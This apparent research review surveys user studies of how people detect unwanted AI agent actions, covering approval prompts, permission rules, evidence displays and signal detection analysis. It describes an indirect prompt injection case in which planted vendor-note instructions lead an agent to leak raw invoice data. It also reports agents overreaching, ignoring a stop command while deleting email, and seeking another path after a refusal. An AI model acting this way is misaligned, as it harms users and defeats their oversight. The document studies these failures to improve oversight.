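# How Well People Notice Unwanted Actions by AI Agents: Evidence from User Studies

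## What counts as noticing an unwanted action, and how studies measure it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, files or an email account. Chatbots mostly respond to questions, but an agent, as *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes it, takes a high-level goal from the user, turns it into a plan and acts on it. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a trip to a meeting in Chicago for under $700 and email the itinerary to a colleague. The agent searches for flights, fills in the passenger form, pays, looks through the inbox for the colleague's address and sends the message. Each action is a step, and the whole sequence is a trajectory. Ordinary subscribers now use agents that buy things and send messages for them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*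 (Yan, 2026) examines how people without a software background supervise such agents.

The user rarely sees the trajectory itself. The interface shows a trace of it, made up of descriptions of the steps, the agent's reasoning text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" in this sense and describes a pizza order in which the trace didn't match the trajectory. According to the text, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed two.

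Agent products rely on users to catch such slips. They ask for approval before some actions and advise people to double-check the results. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. To measure its reliability, researchers must first decide what the overseer should have caught.

### Errors, overreach, manipulation and assumptions

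An unwanted action is a step that is erroneous, unrequested or harmful from the user's point of view. The clearest case is an error, where the agent tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong, for instance by booking a flight for the 16th when the meeting is on the 15th.

Overreach means any action outside what the user asked for, whether or not it does damage. Yan scripted a simulated day in which an agent dealt with an inbox, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven of its 18 actions served the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond them, and included adding $12 of travel insurance, phoning the airport to confirm the flight and reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Yan separates whether the task authorised an action from whether the user wants the agent to take it unprompted. The ride to the airport was part of the task, yet a user might still want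 the agent to ask before paying. A user can also see that nobody requested the phone call and be glad of it. So a participant's approval of an overreaching action doesn't show whether they missed the overreach or noticed it and didn't mind.

An attacker can also cause harm by planting text in web pages, emails or documents to steer any agent that reads it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation,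 because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Agents also make choices that the user never thought to specify. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations: the average price, the highest price, or weekends only.

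Whether an unstated assumption counts as an unwanted action depends on the person and sometimes on the moment, since several participants changed their goals after seeing partial results. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes assumptions an agent makes when requirements are incomplete from deviations from what the user specified. This distinction is sensible for scoring, but users don't seem to follow it in practice. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people interrupt web agents over plainly wrong clicks and also over preferences that their instructions left incomplete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored generously, counting a default choice as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. A stricter rule would have reclassified some successes as missed errors.

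Users' complaints cover an even wider range of unwanted actions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. They sorted the 6,623 incidents into 23 categories. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the incidents, work outside the task 7.5%, consequential actions taken without asking 4.2% and exposed information 2.5%. These figures show how varied the failures are, but they are weak evidence of how often each occurs, because people post about what annys them and every incident was one that somebody noticed. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that respondents rated as more severe were also rated as harder to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they judged how noticeable a failure would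 be, which is weaker evidence than observing whether people notice it.

### Where noticing can fail

A user can catch the wrong flight date only if the interface shows it. The user then has to look at the date, realise that it is wrong, and stop the payment or get the ticket changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes similar steps for human oversight of AI in general. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly, and have a feasible way to intervene at that point.

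Noticing can fail at any point in this chain. If an approval prompt gives only the name of the file and the recipient, even an attentive reviewer cannot see that the file contains raw invoice rows. In the aquarium task, the information about residency did appear, but only two participants noticed it. One got a question about it from the interface, and the other happened to be watching at the right time. A user may also read "16 March" on the screen and not see a problem because they have forgotten the date of the meeting.

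People who recognise a problem may still not act on it. One participant saw that the agent was working from an unofficial website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Sometimes the person does act, but the system doesn't respond. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

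A low detection rate can come from any of these failures, and they need different fixes. For example, larger screenshots won't help someone who saw the problem but did nothing about it.

### Feeling careful, checking, and catching the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the agent's work, running extra tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether the checking found and fixed the fault.

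Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight can differ widely. A traveller who scrolls through every screenshot, feels sure that all is well and then misses the meeting scores high on the first two and zero on effective oversight. Another traveller glances at the confirmation for two seconds, sees the wrong date, "16 March", and cancels. Dissanayake and colleagues found the first pattern in an experiment with a coding agent, whose users were often highly confident in work that still contained a fault. Studies therefore can't use satisfaction surveys or click logs as a substitute for measuring detection rates.

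Even a direct measure of noticing needs a threshold. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. The loose definition of noticing counted any answer of "yes" or "unsure", while the strict one also required a correct description of the attack. Fewer than 10% of people in the baseline condition met the loose definition, and fewer than 3% of participants met the strict one. The loose definition is the better guide if vague unease is enough to make a person pause before paying.

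### How researchers build the studies

Most experiments use seeded faults, which are errors or harmful steps that the researchers plant. Every participant then faces the same faults, and the researchers know what there was to find. However, the detection rate depends on which faults they chose, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really produce. Researchers can instead let an agent run and see what goes wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in their first study, with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a browser agent. The faults were real, but they differed between participants, and the researchers had to check each result by hand against goals that had sometimes changed during the task.

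Studies don't have to use a live agent. Yan's agent followed a fixed script, so that changes in the model's behavior couldn't cause differences between participants' sessions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their visitors, participants watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator so they didn't have to sit through the long waits. A related method is the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people do by hand what a finished system would do automatically. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the summaries and screenshot annotations for recorded runs themselves, so they could test three displays before the software to produce them existed.

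In a within-subjects design, each participant tries every condition. This cancels out the large differences between careful and careless people, so the study needs fewer participants. But participants also learn from earlier conditions, and someone who has caught one planted fault knows to look for the next. Researchers vary the order of the conditions to spread this effect across them, but that does not remove it. In a between-subjects design, each participant gets only one condition, so the study needs more people. Hossain and colleagues had 80 participants, 20 for each of four interfaces. Li and colleagues combined the two designs. Each person saw one kind of warning and worked through three of the nine attack scenarios, because all nine would have taken more than two hours.

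Studies also differ in when people check. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversee agents at every stage of a run, by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. An experiment usually isolates one of these. The timing matters because a person who first notices an unwanted payment in the next morning's trace can at best undo it, when they could have prevented it if asked to approve it beforehand.

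Participants' beliefs about their job probably matter as much as any of this. Hossain and colleagues asked people to act as reviewers who approve or deny requests, which measures what people can catch when checking is their job. Li and colleagues encouraged a natural focus on the task and gave no hint that the study was about security, which comes closer to measuring what people catch while trying to get something else done. Bad actions are also far more common in most experiments than they are likely to be in daily life. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were violations, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach.

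### Detection rate, false alarms and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of unwanted actions that people notice or refuse. A reviewer who refuses everything has a detection rate of 100%, so researchers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that people wrongly flag or refuse. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues report both the share of unsafe requests that people approved and the share of legitimate requests they approved. Yan reports the share of overreach blocked and the share of required actions completed. Some of Yan's participants had written standing rules beforehand, and a "never" rule blocked overreach without anyone reviewing it, so the blocking rate in that group measures the whole permission system and not just how well people notice overreach.

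Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It models each step as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Unwanted steps give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both kinds of step have the same spread:

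d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell good steps from bad ones. The reviewer is reluctant to object if c is positive and ready to object if it is negative.

Two hypothetical reviewers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 steps, 20 of them bad. Both refuse 16 of the bad steps. Ana also refuses 8 of the 80 good steps, and Ben refuses 32 of them.

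| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Ana, after a stern warning | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Ana and Ben have the same detection rate, but two thirds of Ana's refusals are justified, compared with only one third of Ben's. Ben would stop his agent needlessly at least once in almost every booking. In the last row, Ana catches more bad steps after the warning, but her d′ is unchanged, so she has become more cautious without getting better at telling bad steps from good ones. A designer may still accept the extra needless stops if the bad steps are dangerous enough.

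In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants using a conventional approval prompt refused 54 of 120 violating requests and 10 of 120 legitimate ones. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of about 0.75, which means participants had some ability to tell the requests apart but leaned markedly towards approval.

These are pooled figures for 20 people. Computing d′ for each person is harder, because each judged only six requests of each kind, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of detections and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a different setting. With six trials of each kind, the highest possible d′ is then 2.93, which a flawless reviewer would get.

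Small samples also limit how much an average can show. The 960 decisions in Hossain and colleagues' study came from 80 people, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 960 independent decisions would. The researchers accounted for this in their statistical model and reported 95% intervals, which give the range of values that are plausible given the model and data. When the interval for a difference between two interfaces includes zero, we can't tell from the data whether one is better than the other.

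## Confirmation prompts: how often people approve actions they did not ask for

A confirmation prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a ride to the airport, and the agent also tries to buy travel insurance. The agent pauses and shows a box that reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", with two buttons, Allow and Deny. The traveller compares the description with the original request and presses a button. The pause, the description, the comparison and the decision can each go wrong.

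### How a prompt can fail

Agents sometimes act without asking for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any of them in advance. These products change quickly, so they may no longer behave this way.

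Users also turn off confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts. Leaving prompts on could have meant answering hundreds per session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to problems, because few people report a session that went well.

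In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Even with a clear description of an action, people tend to judge whether it looks good and forget to check whether they wanted all of it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to their mother asking about work. The participants then compared their own draft with an agent's draft that revealed something sensitive, such as confidential business information, and 48% preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good.

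Afterwards, participants rated how harmful each disclosure was, so the researchers measured leaks by each person's own standards. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both drafts had also sent the agent's. Many participants explained their choice by the tone or wording of the message. These rates may not match real use, because participants stated preferences in a survey rather than sending messages, and because the researchers deliberately picked drafts that leaked. However, as in ordinary use, nobody had told the participants to look for leaks.

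Pressing a button may not have the effect the user expects. "Always Allow" can authorise far more than the action on the screen. "Deny" may not prevent the unwanted result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. The user may then have to recognise the same unwanted result in a different request.

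### Approving each action, automated review and rules written in advance

Yan's experiment is the most direct test of how ordinary users handle these prompts. It took place in August 2026 and included 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them overreach, under one of three designs:

- 34 people allowed or refused every action.
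- 44 people had help from automated review. A language model had judged each action beforehand, let eight through and referred ten to the participant.
- 35 people first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

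All prompts described the action in the same plain language, including the relevant amount, recipient or data.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

Rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through in one simulated day. Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8), but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

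The rules saved only an estimated 12.9 seconds compared with approving each action, and the interval ran from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people would write the rules only once.

People who approved each action allowed 94.1% of the required actions, and people with automated review allowed 96.9%. Completion also stayed high in the group that used rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 of that group's 385 required actions.

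People asked to approve each action distinguished overreach from required actions fairly well (d′ of about 1.8) but leaned towards approval (c of about 0.66). Both values come from the formulas in the previous section and count every approval of overreach as a miss, although some participants may have welcomed the action.

The approval rates for individual actions suggest that this happened at least once:

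| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules, when a prompt appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
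| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the phone call, probably because it seemed harmless and useful. Excluding it, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the overreaching actions rather than 40%. The remaining actions include permanent deletion and access to private messages. It is harder to believe that a third of users would have welcomed those, but no real money or messages were at stake, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

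With automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who had been told that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46% of the overreach. At least in this setting, better automatic detection would not have blocked any more unwanted actions, because participants had been asked about every one they let through.

### Why people approved more under their own rules

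Most participants used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. This was often sensible, because a category could mix requested and unrequested actions. The spending category covered both the airport ride, which the user had requested, and the lounge pass, which the user hadn't, so only "ask" made it possible to approve one and refuse the other. The private-information category contained only overreach, and 23 people chose "ask" for it, but they could not have known what the agent would try to read.

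People with rules approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that reached them as prompts, or 67%. The agent carried out 148 overreach actions under rules in total, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. "Ask" rules alone don't explain the weaker protection under rules. Someone who chooses "ask" for everything faces the same decisions about overreach as someone who approves each action, so we would expect similar results.

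Part of the difference in approval rates comes from selection. People who set "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those prompts went to more permissive people. But this selection can't explain the 20-point gap in blocking, because the blocking rate covers all 245 overreach actions in the group, including the 31 that "never" rules stopped.

Tiredness from prompts is also an unlikely explanation, because people who approved each action saw the most prompts and approved the smallest share of the overreach. As far as Yan could measure, the participants with rules did not simply have looser standards either. Everyone had answered questions about similar actions before the task, and accounting for their answers barely changed the gap in approvals between rules and automated review. People with rules approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the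 assistant should never take. The data fit two explanations, that they reconsidered once they saw the details or that they paid less attention.

Yan recruited more people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Among the 94 people from the first phase, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved each action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it. However, only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and the interval ran from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

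Writing rules may make people feel protected, so that each prompt looks like evidence that the protection is working. Alternatively, seeing every trivial action may give people a better sense of what the task requires, which makes the lounge pass stand out. Yan's experiment can't separate these explanations because the groups differed in whether they wrote rules, how many prompts they saw and which actions triggered them. A useful follow-up would show everyone a prompt for each of the 18 actions but ask only half of them to write rules first. Any difference between the two groups would then come from writing the rules.

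Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, with no reliable differences between them. A company that asked its users whether they felt in control would therefore have missed the problem.

### Requests for data the agent does not need

Prompts about data are similarly difficult because users have to judge what data a task requires. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions, a quarter of which included data that the task didn't need. Participants could share or refuse the data, either once or always.

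Wu and colleagues first asked participants about privacy concerns, which tends to make people more careful, and every permission question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Even so, 97.0% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once.

The researchers also asked participants which data they thought the agent needed for a request. Participants shared about 78% of the items they wrongly believed were necessary and about 38% of those they correctly recognised as unnecessary. Misunderstanding what a task required was therefore not the only cause of oversharing, and explaining the requirements would not address the other causes.

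People seem to have responded more to how sensitive the data sounded than to whether the task needed it. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where a tool needed them, but shared the name of a workspace in about 89% of cases where it was irrelevant. Judging data by how sensitive it sounds is reasonable when the stakes are uncertain, but people may then share data that sounds unimportant and turns out to matter. The figures depend on the researchers' lists of what each tool needed, and the participants made choices about a hypothetical assistant.

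### Narrower approvals

A person who clicks "Always Allow" for one file search may also be approving later searches of every other folder. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system built to limit such broad approvals. For example, when an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder only. ConLeash then permits further searches there and prompts again if the agent tries to search the whole home directory.

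The researchers had 16 people compare ConLeash with conventional prompts. Each person completed three tasks from a pool of six with each interface. In four of the six, the agent did more than it was asked to do. For example, it emailed a project update to the requested colleagues and then sent confidential revenue figures to two outside addresses. With ConLeash, 46.3% of participants' decisions were "Always Allow", compared with 13.3% under conventional prompts. Every such permission under ConLeash had a boundary, which makes the increase less concerning. ConLeash then approved 41.9% of the agent's tool calls based on earlier decisions.

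This means people grant standing permission more readily when it is narrow, and then see fewer prompts. The published results cover the permissions people granted and their ratings of the two interfaces, but they don't show whether people refuse an important prompt or how often they detected actions that went too far. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference, though one of the researchers who built it moderated each session.

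Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions by software developers, in which they had identified 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. Conventional standing permissions would have let all 291 run without a prompt, while ConLeash caught 278. Narrower permissions can therefore ensure that users are asked about such actions more often, but Yan's results show how often people may still answer "allow".

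Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, for example by offering to allow all messages to a recipient the user has approved several times. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives a reason for caution. Practitioners may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, and a system that treats those approvals as preferences would turn mistaken approvals into permanent rules.

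### Approval fatigue and earlier research on warnings

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to confirmation prompts when they come often and are nearly always harmless. Of the 16 people in the ConLeash study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. These answers come from a screening questionnaire, so they describe habits and don't measure how attention falls over time. Yan's study can't measure this well either, because the session was short and overreach was common.

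The problem is much older than AI agents. Android phones used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and ran a laboratory experiment to study whether people used these lists. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a talk that 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42% did not know they existed.

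Repetition can also teach people to respond to how a dialog looks. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers attribute this to habituation, arguing that people had seen so many software licence agreements that they blindly accepted dialogs that looked like one.

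People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings in real use. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past about a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. After Google redesigned Chrome's insecure-connection warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

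Habituation probably carries over to agents, because their prompts often look alike and people should usually approve them. The browser results carry over less directly. A browser shows a warning when it has a specific reason to suspect danger, so it can recommend leaving the page. Agents often ask for approval without such a reason, and they would finish very little work if designers made "Deny" the prominent choice every time.

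Some evidence suggests that warning design matters with agents too. In Li and colleagues' experiment with secretly compromised agents, 8.6% of people noticed something unusual when they saw a notice at the start of the session, 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside every response, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted them if the output was suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes (about 100 people per group in the methods, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

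The alert helped more when the output was easier to check. For a web search, where people could check a citation, the noticing rate rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. For travel booking, where finding the manipulated price took more work, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

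## Showing more evidence at the moment of approval

In Yan's experiment, people could spot an unrequested action from the approval prompt alone. For example, a traveller who never asked for insurance can see that "Add $12 travel insurance" is extra. Other actions are wrong only because of something the agent did several steps earlier, so even a careful reader can't detect the problem from the prompt.

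### Actions that are wrong because of earlier steps

In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user allowed only summary totals, but the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. To recognise this cumulative violation, a reviewer has to connect the user's restriction, the file's contents, and the request to send it. Showing the recipient in large type would help a reviewer catch a local violation, such as a file going to the wrong person, but it would not show that the file contains forbidden rows.

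*SEAM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a similar kind of harm more formally. A careful reader would judge the instruction and each screen harmless on its own, yet carrying out the task harms the person it is for. The harm depends on a fact about a person, a fact about an object and a link between them, each on a different page. For instance, one page might show a colleague's allergy, another a meal's ingredients and a third the colleague's order. The harm occurs at the final confirmation, after at least 10 to 12 steps. The tests measure agents, not people, but someone asked to approve only that last step is in a worse position to notice the harm than the agent, which has at least visited the other pages.

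### Four versions of the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people refuse more violations when the screen shows the missing facts. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, 20 for each interface. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 were violations.

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the pending action.
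- The second interface added the exact arguments, which are the values the agent passes to a tool.
- The third added the user's restriction and an event log, which is a record of executed actions in time order that the system makes without relying on the agent's account.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but combined them into a statement of consequences above the decision buttons.

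According to the statement in the invoice case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. The statement did not identify this as a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the restriction. They could also open the log entries that supported the statement.

| | Bare prompt | Exact arguments | Restriction and event log | Consequence statement |
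|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating (higher is heavier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

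Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the event log than with the bare prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence statement. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more facts.

It is less clear which facts helped, because the first two interfaces did not display the user's restriction and the third introduced it together with the log. The restriction and the exact arguments might be enough to expose many local violations. Testing an interface that shows both without the log would be useful, because a product can repeat the user's own words far more easily than it can build a reliable log.

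The scenarios may also have contained clues that a real attacker would avoid leaving. Of the 120 violating requests shown with the log, 80 were cumulative and 40 were local. If the mix was the same for the bare prompt, at most 40 of the 54 violations that people refused there were local, and at least 14 were wrong only because of history people could not see. If people had refused cumulative violations only as often as legitimate requests, they would have refused about seven, so the short descriptions probably did contain clues.

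The extra evidence took effort to read, and the median decision took about twice as long with the consequence statement as with the bare prompt. At that pace, the 18 prompts in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes. The extra time might be reasonable for a payment or a file leaving the company, but few people would accept it for every calendar entry.

Hossain and colleagues also report better calibration, meaning people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether the decision was right. But the score also improves when people make more correct decisions. Someone who always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy would score 0.216 with the bare prompt and 0.155 with the consequence statement. The observed scores are only slightly better, so most of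 the improvement comes from higher accuracy and is weak evidence that people became better at recognising their own mistakes.

### Better discrimination and greater caution

With each added layer of evidence, people approved fewer violating requests but also fewer legitimate ones. They may have become better at telling the two apart, or simply readier to refuse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight of AI, and the formulas for d′ and c given earlier can separate the two explanations here. The following values are a calculation from Hossain and colleagues' pooled data, not results that they reported:

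| Interface | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and event log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Discrimination improved, and the lean towards approval nearly disappeared. If people with the consequence statement had refused only 8.3% of legitimate requests, as people with the bare prompt did, then with a d′ of 1.77 they would have approved about 35% of violations. By this estimate, better discrimination accounts for about 20 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and greater caution for the other 11.

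The split depends on how "equally cautious" is defined. If c had stayed at 0.75 while d′ rose to 1.77, unsafe approvals would have fallen by only about 10 points, because part of the improvement in discrimination would have led to fewer refusals of legitimate requests.

Greater caution may be reasonable, since people who can see the restriction have a reason to refuse that people with a bare prompt lack. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a similar effect in juries, where instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent defendants. The high share of violations may also have made participants more willing to refuse. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on detecting fake identity cards, people leaned further towards accepting cards when fakes were rare,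 with no detectable change in d′.

Pooling creates another problem. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data only when those people have similar sensitivity and similar thresholds. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of 0 and the other a c of 1. Together they would refuse about 67% of bad requests and 9% of good ones, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.78. This loss of 0.22 is larger than the 0.17 difference between the log and the consequence statement, so that difference could arise just because thresholds varied more among the people who used the log.

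The gain in d′ from the bare prompt to the consequence statement also has a large sampling error. If we treat every decision as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.1, while the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals is about five times its standard error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people refused more violations when shown more information, but weaker evidence that they became better at telling violations from legitimate requests.

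### Is a consequence statement better than a log?

The statement should have an advantage because it saves people the work of connecting the facts themselves. The alerts that Li and colleagues tested helped least where the output took the most work to check. If the effort of checking limits what people notice, doing part of that work for them should help.

Hossain and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 points lower with the consequence statement than with the log. After adjusting for task type, task length, trial order and differences between people and scenarios, they estimated a reduction of 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the result does not rule out no effect or a small increase.

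If the probabilities behind that interval follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, there is about a 90% chance that the statement helped at all. A designer choosing between the two interfaces today could reasonably prefer the one with the statement, but its advantage is not yet established. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it (commit to a plan before seeing the data). They also do not report assigning people to interfaces at random.

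The other differences are mostly uncertain too. With the statement, comprehension was 5.1 points higher (95% interval −4.1 to 14.8) and approval of legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower (−10.9 to 7.5 for the change). The time saving was clearer, at 5.4 seconds per decision (0.1 to 11.0 for this set of scenarios).

The results for different kinds of violation do not show clearly why the statement might help:

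| Violations approved | Event log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| In 12-step workflows | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The reductions were about the same size for cumulative and local violations, at 9 and 8 percentage points. If the main benefit came from connecting earlier steps, the reduction should have been larger for cumulative violations. The statement may also have drawn attention to the action itself, or the differences may be noise. People still approved 7 of the 40 local violations when the restriction and the exact action were both on the screen, so missing information was not the only problem.

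People who saw the statement did no better than people who saw the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Both groups approved 23% of them. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that a diagram of the chain might work better. This is plausible, but people with the statement approved these violations at about their usual rate (24% overall), while people with the log did better than usual, having approved 36% of the other violations. With only 30 decisions per interface, each 23% has a plausible range of roughly 12% to 41%, so either interface could be substantially better.

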